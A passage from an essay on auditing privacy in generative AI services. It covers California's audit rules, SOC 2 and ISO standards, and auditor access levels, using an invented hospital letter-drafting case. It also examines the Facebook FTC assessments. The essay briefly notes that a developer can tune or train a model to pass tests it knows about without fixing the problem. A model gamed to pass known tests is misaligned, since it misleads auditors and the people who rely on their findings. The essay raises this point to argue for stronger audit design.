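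Training triggers the duty to carry out an assessment only for certain AI systems, such as those that recognise faces or make significant decisions. A company that trains a general chatbot on its users' chats would need an assessment only if something else triggered one, as sensitive information in the chats might.

Whether a business must have an annual cybersecurity audit depends mainly on its size. Businesses with revenue above about $26.6 million must have one if they handle the data of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive data of at least 50,000 consumers. So must any business that earns half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Larger businesses have to start first.

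| Annual revenue | Period the first audit covers | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2028 | 1 April 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 1 January 2028 to 1 January 2029 | 1 April 2029 |
| Less than $50 million | 1 January 2029 to 1 January 2030 | 1 April 2030 |

The official text of the rules, CPPA (2026), lists 18 components for auditors to assess where they apply, including access controls, logs, vendor oversight and deletion. Auditors must base their findings mainly on documents, tests, samples and interviews rather than on management's assurances. This requirement writes something close to the fourth premise of the argument for governance audits into law. But the audit is about security. None of the 18 components directly covers whether an opt-out from training works, so a business could pass while training on the chats of people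 who had opted out.

The rules would do little to protect the hypothetical hospital's patients, because California's consumer privacy law exempts patient information that HIPAA already covers and generally doesn't apply to non-profit organisations, which many hospitals are. The auditor can still follow the rule about evidence.

### What the common standards cover

Companies often answer questions about privacy with a certificate or an auditor's report. The four standards they cite most often all have gaps when applied to generative AI.

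| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27701 | How an organisation manages personal data, including its purposes, vendors and responses to people's requests | Whether a model has memorised personal data or infers it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages the AI it builds or uses, including impact assessments, data and suppliers | Whether a particular model or product protects privacy; it has fewer detailed privacy controls than ISO/IEC 27701 |
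| SOC 2 | An accountant's report on a service company's controls; security is compulsory, while confidentiality and privacy are optional | Anything outside the services and categories the company chose; it includes no tests specific to AI |
| NIST Privacy Framework | A voluntary list of outcomes for managing privacy risk, from which an organisation chooses its targets | How to test for those outcomes; it leads to no certificate |

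SOC 2 reports come in two types. Type 1 covers the design of controls on one date, and Type 2 also covers how well they worked over a period, so a Type 2 report is much better evidence.

*Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations* (Joshi, Hassani et al., 2025) compared several AI frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001. It concluded that managing the risks of other companies' AI tools "remains an unresolved issue" and that many frameworks leave it unclear who is accountable for what. These conclusions are informed opinion, based on published literature and weekly discussions with industry experts, rather than a measurement of how often the frameworks fail. They describe the hospital's problem well because the hospital depends on two other companies.

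In the hypothetical case, the model's developer offers a SOC 2 Type 2 report that covers only security, from January to June 2026. The auditor can use it to shorten the checks on passwords and encryption, but it doesn't cover whether the developer deletes patients' records after drafting a letter, or anything from July to September.

### Criteria and boundary in the hospital case

From the law, the contracts and the hospital's own promises, the auditor writes four criteria:

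- Patient details go only to companies that have signed the agreement HIPAA requires.
- No outside company keeps a patient's record or a draft after returning the draft to the hospital.
- Each letter contains only what its recipient needs.
- A doctor reads each letter before it leaves.

The third criterion goes further than the law. HIPAA usually limits disclosures to the minimum necessary, but that limit doesn't apply when one doctor sends information to another for treatment. A doctor referring a patient to a knee surgeon could lawfully mention the patient's abortion 15 years earlier. Most patients would think this improper, and it would violate contextual integrity because the surgeon has no use for the information.

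The auditor sets the boundary by following a patient's record from the hospital's database to every place that receives any part of it. The audit therefore covers the software company, the developer and any companies they use. The auditor stops at the specialist who receives the letter, because the specialist's own duties apply from then on. A boundary drawn around "the assistant" would probably have left out the software company's suppliers.

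### Who is responsible for what

A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own service. Mökander and colleagues point out that when one company develops a general model and others adapt it, responsibility for the harm it causes becomes harder to assign. It helps to ask who could have prevented a particular failure.

The developer controls what went into the training data and what its servers keep. The software company decides how much of each record to send and which services to send it to. The hospital decides who may use the assistant and how much time doctors have for checking drafts. Some protections require action from two of these organisations. For example, the software company has to request zero data retention, and the developer has to honour the request. Each might assume the other has dealt with it, so the hospital should name one of its own staff to get confirmation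 from both.

Under California's rules, a vendor may use personal information only for the specific purposes in its contract, and must pass the same terms on to its subcontractors. The vendor must also give a covered business's cybersecurity auditor the relevant information it holds. The business can reserve the right in its contract to test or audit the vendor at least once every 12 months. According to the CPPA, a business that never checks "might not be able to rely on the defense" that it had no reason to suspect a violation.

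The hospital can't count on the law to give it the same right. HIPAA requires companies that handle patient records to make their books and records available to the federal government, but not to the hospital that hired them. The GDPR, by contrast, requires contracts with such companies to allow audits. An American hospital has to negotiate for that right, preferably before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale.

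### Kinds of access

What an auditor can find depends heavily on what the companies let them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. The last column applies each to the invented hospital.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it permits | Use in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Test sets and attacks by prompting | Seeing whether drafts include details the recipient doesn't need |
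| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Attacks guided by those probabilities | Membership inference |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal workings, and the ability to train it further | Stronger attacks and study of what the model represents internally | A more thorough search for memorised records |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, deployment details and internal test results | Evaluation of the data and methods, and better-aimed tests | Finding out what the developer trained on and what its service keeps |

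Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Tests can't cover every input, and a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. An auditor who sees only the final output also can't tell whether the model makes few mistakes or a filter is removing them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. This is compatible with the other paper's explanation of why black-box access is not enough. The hospital's auditor has to send test letters through the live assistant, because the developer's documents may describe a version that is no longer in service, but these tests can't show how long the developer keeps the letters.

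If the auditor can negotiate access to only one thing, retention records are more useful than the model's weights, because three of the hospital's four criteria do not depend on what the weights contain. Casper and colleagues argue for white-box access mostly as a way to find dangerous behaviour and hidden abilities, though their argument also applies to memorised records. The auditor also needs to interview staff and see who opened which drafts.

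Letting an auditor read thousands of letters creates its own privacy risk, because one more stranger then knows about the patients' illnesses. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors develop their tests on mock versions of a model and its data, then submit the tests to run on the real ones. Similarly, the auditor can write a program using invented letters, and the hospital can run it on the 78,000 real ones and return only the totals. When somebody has to read real letters, the auditor can do so on the hospital's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

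### Grades of assurance

Because auditors' access varies so much, two audits with the same favourable conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the most advanced developers.

At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks testing a system and reading a limited set of documents, and they take much of what the company tells them on trust. At level 2, they spend months interviewing staff, repeating some of the company's own tests, and confirming that the model they examined is the one in service. Audits at either level can reveal carelessness but are much less likely to reveal fraud. Level 3 would involve years of continuous oversight and the authority to examine anything. At level 4, auditors could detect deliberate deception even by a company with great resources. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that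 neither level 3 nor level 4 was feasible yet.

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Few hospitals would pay that to check a letter-writing tool. But if 1,000 of the developer's customers shared a level 2 audit, it might cost each about $1,000. The shared audit could establish what the developer keeps and deletes, and each hospital would still check its own staff and software.

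The levels are meant for whole companies and mainly concern safety and security, but the hospital's auditor can still apply the idea by grading the evidence behind each finding. A finding the auditor confirmed by searching the logs should get a higher grade than one based only on what the developer said.

### When the developer refuses

The developer may reasonably refuse to hand over its deletion logs because they contain information about other customers, but there are other ways to check them. The auditor could give the developer the details of ten invented patients and watch on a shared screen as its engineers search for them. Or an auditor whom both sides trust could inspect the logs and report only on the hospital's data.

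If the developer refuses these too, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors make "adverse inferences", counting an unjustified refusal against the company. The financial auditing standards they cite are more cautious: an auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. For the hospital, "we could not confirm deletion" is more accurate than "the developer keeps patients' records". Whichever the auditors report, the hospital should stop telling patients that every copy is deleted.

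The hospital can also arrange things so that it has less to take on trust:

- The software can replace names and record numbers with codes before sending a record, and put them back in the finished letter. This helps most patients, but a rare disease and a small town may be enough to identify someone.
- The hospital can choose a service that runs in isolated hardware and check its attestation.
- It can run an open model on its own computers. The developer then receives nothing, but the hospital becomes responsible for all the security and deletion that it used to pay for.
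- It can keep the assistant away from the most sensitive records, such as psychiatric notes, or stop using it.

Running an open model is the most complete solution when a developer refuses an audit, but a small hospital with few engineers might protect its patients' privacy less well than the developer did.

Governments can compel AI companies to disclose information that customers can only request. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported on 15 October that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News. The FTC sent each company 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi,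 2026). On 26 October, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

The FTC investigates unfair or deceptive practices. With internal documents and testimony, it could compare what a company promised about privacy with what its staff knew, which no test of a model can do. But a subpoena is a poor substitute for an audit. An agency issues one when it suspects a problem and may never publish what it learns, while the hospital needs to decide about its letters now.

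### What the hospital's auditor finds

The auditor gathers several kinds of evidence, partly to use one kind to correct another. The table gives the main findings, starting with the two from the earlier model tests.

| Finding | Source | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None of 2,000 attempts to extract another person's details succeeded | Model tests | Supports keeping the model |
| 6 of 500 drafts for invented patients included a sensitive detail the recipient didn't need | Model tests | Acceptable if doctors check the drafts |
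| Doctors signed 31% of letters within five seconds of opening them | Logs | The hospital can't rely on those checks |
| When drafting fails, the software sends the start of the draft to an error-monitoring company that has signed no agreement | Service test | The hospital must stop this at once |
| In August, the software company added a backup service that its zero-retention terms don't cover; 3,120 requests went there | Documents and logs | The developer could keep these records for up to 30 days |
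| Two secretaries paste letters into a public chatbot to translate them for patients | Interviews | Patient details leave by a route that nobody tested |
| The developer won't show its deletion logs, and its SOC 2 report doesn't cover deletion | Documents | The hospital can't confirm its main promise to patients |
| All 60 sampled occasions when the software company's support staff opened a draft had a valid reason | Logs | Supports keeping the software company |

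The model tests alone led to a recommendation to keep the assistant, provided doctors check the drafts. After the full audit, the auditor concludes that the hospital should suspend the assistant until the software company has turned off the error reports and the backup service, and should restart it only with a better way of checking letters.

The testers were right about the model, but their recommendation fails because it depends on doctors, whom they didn't study. If 1.2% of the 78,000 drafts contained an unnecessary sensitive detail, as in the tests, 936 letters did. If doctors signed 31% of those almost immediately, about 290 patients may have had such a detail sent to a stranger. The tests found only six cases, so the true number of patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 630, and real records may differ from invented ones.

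The interviews make the figure of 31% less certain. Most of the doctors admit they sign letters in batches at the end of the day, but two explain that they read drafts in a preview window, which the log doesn't record. An auditor who used only the log would have accused them unfairly. The interviews are also the only evidence that the secretaries use a public chatbot. Joshi and colleagues call such unauthorised use of AI "Shadow AI", and it is hard to find in a company's records because the company doesn't know it is happening.

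The hospital could have reacted to the bad news by buying a different model. This would have been expensive and wouldn't have changed the error reports, the hasty signatures or the secretaries' translations. Because the case is invented, it can show how a model can pass its tests in a service that fails patients, but not how often real audits change a verdict.

### Follow-up

Each finding needs a person responsible for fixing it, a deadline and a way to check the repair. For the error reports, the auditor can deliberately cause a failure in a draft for an invented patient and check whether anything leaves the hospital. For the backup service, the hospital needs written confirmation from the developer that it has deleted the 3,120 records, and should note that this check relies on the developer's word.

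Hasty signatures are harder to fix. If the software made doctors wait ten seconds before signing, the log would look better, but the doctors might spend the ten seconds on something else. The software could instead highlight sensitive details that seem unrelated to the letter's purpose. The hospital could test this by telling doctors that it will occasionally add letters about invented patients to their queues, planting such details in those letters, and counting how many the doctors remove.

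The secretaries started using a public chatbot because some patients couldn't read English. If the hospital simply forbids it, those patients will get letters they can't understand, or the secretaries will carry on in secret. Adding translation to the approved assistant would remove their reason for using the public one.

Repairs also don't help patients whose information has already been exposed. HIPAA requires the hospital to tell affected patients about a breach within 60 days of discovering it, unless it can show a low probability that their information was compromised. The hospital therefore has to find out which patients' drafts reached the error-monitoring company, and the 60 days may already have started when the auditor delivers the report.

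Finally, the findings will go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors list the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion when one of them stops being true. They suggest reviewing slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing major changes as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing settings automatically. At the hospital, a new version of the model should lead to new tests, and a new supplier to a check of its contract. An automatic alert could tell the hospital whenever the software sends data to an unfamiliar address, which would have revealed the error-monitoring company in the first week of April.

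## Whether governance audits can be trusted

The auditor in the invented hospital case found serious problems by searching logs, interviewing staff and deliberately causing failures. An auditor who only read the policies and asked managers whether staff followed them would probably have passed the assistant. Real privacy audits vary in the same way. One of the best-documented cases concerns Facebook, which passed people's data to outside companies and lost track of it, a problem chatbot companies share.

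### What Facebook had to prove

In 2011 Facebook agreed to settle charges by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. The FTC alleged that Facebook let users restrict posts and profile details to their friends but still shared them with the developers of any apps those friends used. The settlement became a binding order in August 2012. The order required Facebook to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and to have an independent professional certify every two years that its privacy controls were working.

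FTC officials expected a lot from these reviews. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) quotes the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, who predicted that auditors would "make sure they are actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy".

Facebook chose the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). In a letter, Facebook (2015) told the FTC that nine assertions, or statements by management about what the company does, defined its privacy programme, and that 61 controls supported those assertions. PwC tested the controls but left out companies that Facebook had bought and still ran independently, except where they used Facebook's systems or controls.

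The FTC wanted PwC to verify in detail how its review had covered the companies Facebook bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it to the FTC. When the FTC asked about this again in 2017, PwC sent a short letter confirming that Facebook's explanation was consistent with PwC's report.

That report covered 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had been "operating with sufficient effectiveness". But PwC based this opinion on the privacy programme as Facebook's management had described it, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018).

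### Where users' data was going

The fullest account of the same years is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019). Facebook settled the case, so no court tested the allegations at trial. The complaint alleges that when someone installed an app, its developer could collect dozens of kinds of information about that person's friends, including their religion, political views and relationships. Friends could stop this only through a setting on a separate page about apps, which people who used no apps had little reason to visit.

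One developer was a researcher who ran a personality survey for Cambridge Analytica, a political advertising firm. According to the *Complaint* (2019) filed by the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, about 270,000 people took the survey, and the researcher gave the firm data on about 30 million Americans. That is roughly 110 people for each person who agreed to take part. The campaign group EPIC (2018) puts the total at 87 million users.

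The table combines the dates in the two complaints with those of PwC's work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2012 | The FTC's order becomes final |
| December 2012 | Facebook removes a warning that friends' apps may receive what users share |
| 2013 | PwC finds little evidence that Facebook checked how device makers used its data |
| Summer 2014 to May 2015 | The researcher passes users' data to Cambridge Analytica |
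| April 2015 | Facebook stops most apps from collecting friends' data, but privately lets more than two dozen developers continue |
| December 2015 | Facebook learns of the transfer to Cambridge Analytica |
| April 2017 | PwC reports that Facebook's controls worked |
| March 2018 | Facebook discloses the transfer publicly |
| June 2018 | The last of the private arrangements ends |

PwC's favourable opinion therefore covers the month Facebook learned of the transfer and nearly two years of the private arrangements. More than 30 Facebook employees eventually knew about the transfer, but CBS News reported that it was unclear from PwC's published report whether anyone had told PwC.

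PwC could have reached its conclusion without any of the controls malfunctioning. Before giving developers access to data, Facebook mainly required them to accept its policies. An automated tool also checked that each app linked to a privacy policy, but Facebook didn't check whether the policy complied with its rules. Both controls may have worked every time, but their design was flawed because a developer who intended to sell people's data could easily tick a box and add a link.

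PwC did notice a related weakness in its 2013 assessment, when it tested Facebook's data-sharing with Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry phones. It found "limited evidence" that Facebook had monitored whether such companies followed its rules, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018). The public learned of this finding five years later, from a letter Facebook sent to a senator. EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order* records that the FTC did not charge Facebook with breaking the order from 2012 to 2018, despite numerous complaints.

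The case weakens the claim that examining an organisation is enough to establish whether its controls work. PwC examined Facebook for years and gave an assurance that users should not have relied on. But the case also supports the fourth premise, that an evaluator has to look inside. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Facebook's punishment of developers who broke the rules depended partly on how much money they brought in. No outsider could have learned that by testing an app, and Facebook never told PwC.

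### Attestation and independent audit

Gray, who had worked at the FTC, explains how an assessment could be so favourable. Google was under a similar order, and both companies chose a type of review called an attestation, in which management makes assertions and the assessor looks for evidence that they are true. Management also chooses the criteria. This can be circular, with the assessor certifying that a company has a reasonable privacy programme on the basis of the company's own assertion that it does.

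Google's assessment had seven points, including that the company had a written privacy programme, employees who worked on it and a process for assessing risks. The assessor confirmed, for example, that Google had published a privacy policy and trained some of its employees. A company could do all of this and still misuse data every day. Gray quotes a security expert who compares such certificates to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar.

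In an independent audit, the auditor measures the company against criteria the company did not write. *Can FTC consent orders police privacy?*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also distinguishes such audits from assessments. Suppose Facebook's management asserts that it monitors developers. An assessor might ask to see the monitoring policy, interview the team responsible and inspect a few of its cases. An auditor might start from the promise to users that posts marked "Friends" go only to friends. The auditor would build a simple app, have one test user install it, and check whether the app receives a restricted post by that user's friend, which was possible until April 2015.

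Gray also found no sign that the assessments included a map of where personal data went, a check on whether users understood what they had agreed to, or a comparison between the company's practices and its many public statements about privacy. These omissions matter because, in Gray's experience, most FTC privacy cases arise from problems that a company overlooked or failed to disclose properly, and managers can't make assertions about problems they have overlooked.

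The criticism has limits. Gray read heavily redacted reports and could not see the contracts between the companies and their assessors, so the redacted pages may describe some of the work that seemed to be missing. Gray also accepts that an attestation with suitable criteria and enough detail would closely resemble an audit, so the label alone doesn't settle whether a report can be trusted. Anyone relying on a report should find out who chose the criteria and what the assessor tested.

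### What a stricter assessment found

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order. The assessor would now have to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, without relying primarily on management's assertions (FTC, 2019). The order also banned Facebook from misleading the assessor and let the FTC approve or remove the assessor.

Facebook selected a different firm, Protiviti, and the government approved it. Protiviti's first report, covering the six months to April 2021, found that the foundations of an effective programme were in place, but that its "gaps and weaknesses" required substantial further work. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* treated the problems with outside developers as particularly significant, because problems in the same area had led to the earlier case.

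This is encouraging evidence that better rules produce more critical assessments, but the comparison isn't clean, because Protiviti was a different firm looking at a new programme, and Facebook had just paid a record penalty. What followed also shows that finding weaknesses is easier than getting them fixed. Facebook submitted the report in July 2021, and in May 2023 Appel (2023) reported that the FTC was proposing stricter controls. One proposal would have stopped the company from releasing new products until an assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no material gaps. The case was still active in January 2025, when the FTC issued a decision about its authority to change such orders (*Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of*, 2025).

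Facebook described the same report more favourably. Protti (2021), one of its chief privacy officers, wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the settlement had already improved "virtually every aspect" of the company's approach. Readers couldn't easily judge for themselves, because Facebook and the FTC had redacted the specific weaknesses from the version released to MLex, the news service that published *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*.

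### Audits that reward paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems are supposed to control, and that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit without necessarily doing the work well. Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, made a similar argument about privacy in *Industry Unbound* (2021). Waldman interviewed people in technology companies and described privacy work that produced policies, forms and assessments but did little to change what engineers built.

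The assessments of Facebook and Google fit this description well. If an assessor checks whether a privacy policy exists, a company with limited time will write one, and may have less time to find out which developers are selling data. Such an audit could leave people worse off than no audit, because they may share more data after hearing that an independent expert has approved the company.

A favourable report may also protect the company from its regulator. Gray cites FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen's dissent in a 2015 case against the identity-protection company LifeLock. She thought the FTC should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. If regulators accepted that view, a company would have a strong reason to look for a lenient assessor.

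The best reply is that auditors can check the documents against the data. A company that expects auditors to search its backups has to delete the chats, however good its deletion policy looks. But this works only for data the auditors might check. If they always search the backups and never the error reports, companies will learn to delete chats from the backups and may leave them in the error reports.

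Regulators can also punish a company for breaking its written promises, which the objection overlooks. The government based a $5 billion penalty on Facebook's statements about user control and an order forbidding the company to misrepresent that control. The penalty gave other companies a reason to make their statements true, though it didn't help the people whose data Cambridge Analytica already had.

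### Auditors whom the company pays

The FTC needed the assessment, but PwC's letters show the usual commercial relationship, with Facebook as the client. A client that dislikes a critical report can hire another auditor for the next one. This can influence even an honest auditor, because many audit judgements are close, such as whether a weakness is serious enough to mention in the conclusion, and a firm that wants to keep its client has a reason to settle them in the client's favour.

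Good experimental evidence of this effect comes from a different field. In the 2013 paper *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and their factories then polluted less.

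The experiment shows that independent auditing can change what companies do, and that auditors can become much more honest without becoming more skilled. It combined several changes, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The method would also be harder to apply to privacy. Someone can measure a chimney's smoke again the next day, but may not be able to repeat an interview or reconstruct a log that the company has since deleted.

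An auditor paid by the company can still criticize it. PwC, which Facebook selected, recorded the company's weak monitoring of device makers in 2013. An auditor has a reputation to protect, and may face a regulator that can remove it. Facebook also selected Protiviti, but the FTC could remove the firm, and FTC staff could read its full report.

Gray proposes that the FTC hire and direct assessors while the company being assessed pays. US law restricts how agencies may use money from outside sources, but Gray thinks an order could be written to comply. The FTC's order against Herbalife, which sells nutrition products, is a partial precedent. It required the auditor to get the agency's approval for its budget and work plan.

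Changing who pays wouldn't solve everything, because even a fully independent auditor depends on the company for information. Facebook's assessor could not evaluate an enforcement practice that it didn't know existed. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, by Mökander and colleagues, names independence as one of the ideas behind auditing, but its scope excludes who should conduct the audits and how to make companies act on them. The Facebook case suggests that both can determine whether an audit is worthwhile.

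### Audits of a system that keeps changing

By March 2018, when PwC's most recent opinion became relevant to the public, it was 11 months old and covered a period that had ended more than a year before. An AI service can change a lot in that time. OpenAI and xAI removed trackers from their chatbots' pages during a two-week study, and either could have added new ones the following week.

An auditor can reply that a good audit covers a period of time and examines how the company approves changes. If every new tracker needs a privacy review, and the auditor has confirmed that staff carry out these reviews, the audit provides some evidence about trackers the company hasn't added yet. But this gives weaker assurance than inspecting the page, because a reviewer can approve a tracker without understanding what it collects.

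Audits are especially likely to miss mistakes in code. In April 2018 Facebook promised that apps would lose access to the private data of anyone who hadn't used them for 90 days. But according to the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*, Facebook's check did not cover some requests made through a friend who was still using the app, so some apps kept receiving inactive users' data. A Facebook engineer noticed the mistake in June 2020, more than two years later.

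A simple automatic test could have found the mistake much sooner. Facebook could have created two test accounts that were friends, stopped using a test app on one of them, waited 90 days and had the app request that account's data through the other. If Facebook had run this test every day from the launch, it should have found the mistake by late summer 2018.

Frequent tests are much more likely to catch temporary faults. Suppose a setting is wrong for 30 days in a year. One test on a random day has about an 8% chance of catching the error, and 12 tests on independently chosen random days have about a 64% chance. A daily test will catch it if the test can detect that kind of fault. A full audit takes weeks or months, so a company can't repeat it daily, but it can automate some of the auditor's checks and have the auditor verify that they work.

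### Where tests of the model are better

Tests of the model often provide evidence that is cheaper and easier to check than an audit's, so anyone who wants audits to replace them has to justify giving up that evidence. Sending a model 10,000 prompts at one cent each would cost $100, plus the time to design them. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even their least thorough audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Anyone with an account can run the simplest tests, though tests that involve training a model cost more.

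Others can also repeat them, whereas PwC's readers had no way to repeat its interviews, and much of the published report was blacked out.

Tests also make it easier to compare companies. Huang and colleagues could compare five models directly because they gave each the same 950 cases. PwC assessed both Facebook and Google, but against nine assertions for one and seven points for the other. Even with both reports complete, a reader could not have told which company protected people better.

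A company can't satisfy a good test with documents, but it can train a model to pass a test it already knows. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some cases secret and replacing them regularly. A misleading test score is still harder to produce than a misleading written claim, because it takes some engineering.

For several privacy questions, a test is the better evidence:

- **Whether a model can reproduce a particular person's address.** Records can show only that the address was in the training data.
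- **Whether an assistant lets a colleague infer an illness.** No policy can settle this, because the leak depends on how the assistant words its replies.
- **Whether an update made leaks more common.** A tester can run the same prompts on both versions, while the record of the change will usually contain only what the engineers expected.
- **Whether a claimed mathematical guarantee is false.** An attack did this for the faulty differential privacy implementation.

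Published tests can also change companies' behaviour. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested face-analysis software from three companies after an earlier test had found it much less accurate for darker-skinned women. Error rates for those women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points, while two companies that the earlier test had not covered still had error rates of 31% and 23%. Companies may respond differently to findings about privacy than to findings about accuracy, but the study gives more direct evidence of improvement than the first years of assessments at Facebook do.

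Audits and tests therefore cannot replace each other. Even an excellent audit would miss the address and the illness, and a poor one might miss everything while reassuring the public. No set of prompts would have revealed that Facebook treated profitable developers more leniently, or that hosts had apparently processed prompts marked for zero retention.

### Which safeguards answer which objection

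Much of the distrust of audits is about particular ways of conducting them, and different safeguards correct different faults. The table applies each safeguard to Facebook. The examples rely on hindsight, so they show what an audit with that safeguard could have found, though an auditor at the time might not have looked for it.

| Safeguard | Main objection it answers | What it could have revealed at Facebook | What it could miss |
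|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced service tests | Audits reward paperwork | Ordinary apps received posts that users had restricted to friends | Private arrangements with particular developers |
| Auditor access to raw logs | Audits reward paperwork | Some developers still received friends' data after April 2015 | What developers did with the data afterwards |
| Published scope and exceptions | Auditors depend on their clients | PwC left out some companies and had doubts about device makers | Problems the auditor never found |
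| Public oversight of auditors | Auditors depend on their clients | Whether PwC relied too heavily on management | Facts the company hid from the auditor |
| Continuous checks | Audits go out of date | Apps kept receiving inactive users' data | Faults that nobody wrote a check for |

Unannounced tests and raw logs work best together. A tester with an ordinary app would have found nothing wrong after April 2015, because Facebook had ended that access for most developers. The logs would have shown which developers still had it, but only if the auditor searched all the traffic instead of a list Facebook had prepared.

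Financial auditing offers a model for public oversight, since the PCAOB inspects accounting firms' work. Gray notes that its inspectors reported in 2011 on serious problems in more than a third of the PwC financial audits they reviewed, including excessive reliance on what managers said. That is discouraging about the quality of audits, but the public knows about the problems because of the inspections. Gray found no sign that the accountants' professional body checked privacy attestations in the same way.

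Publishing exceptions is probably the easiest improvement, since the auditor has already written them down. Companies can fairly object that describing an open weakness helps attackers. A regulator could let them withhold the technical details until they fix the weakness, with a deadline for doing so, but require them to publish immediately what the auditor examined, what it left out and whether it found anything serious. Under such a rule, Facebook's users could have read in 2013 that the auditor had seen little evidence that anyone checked what device makers did with their data.

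Continuous checks also need outside auditing, because a company can switch off or ignore an alarm. The auditor can create a harmless fault without warning the company, such as a test app that keeps its access after 90 days, and measure how long the company takes to notice and fix it.
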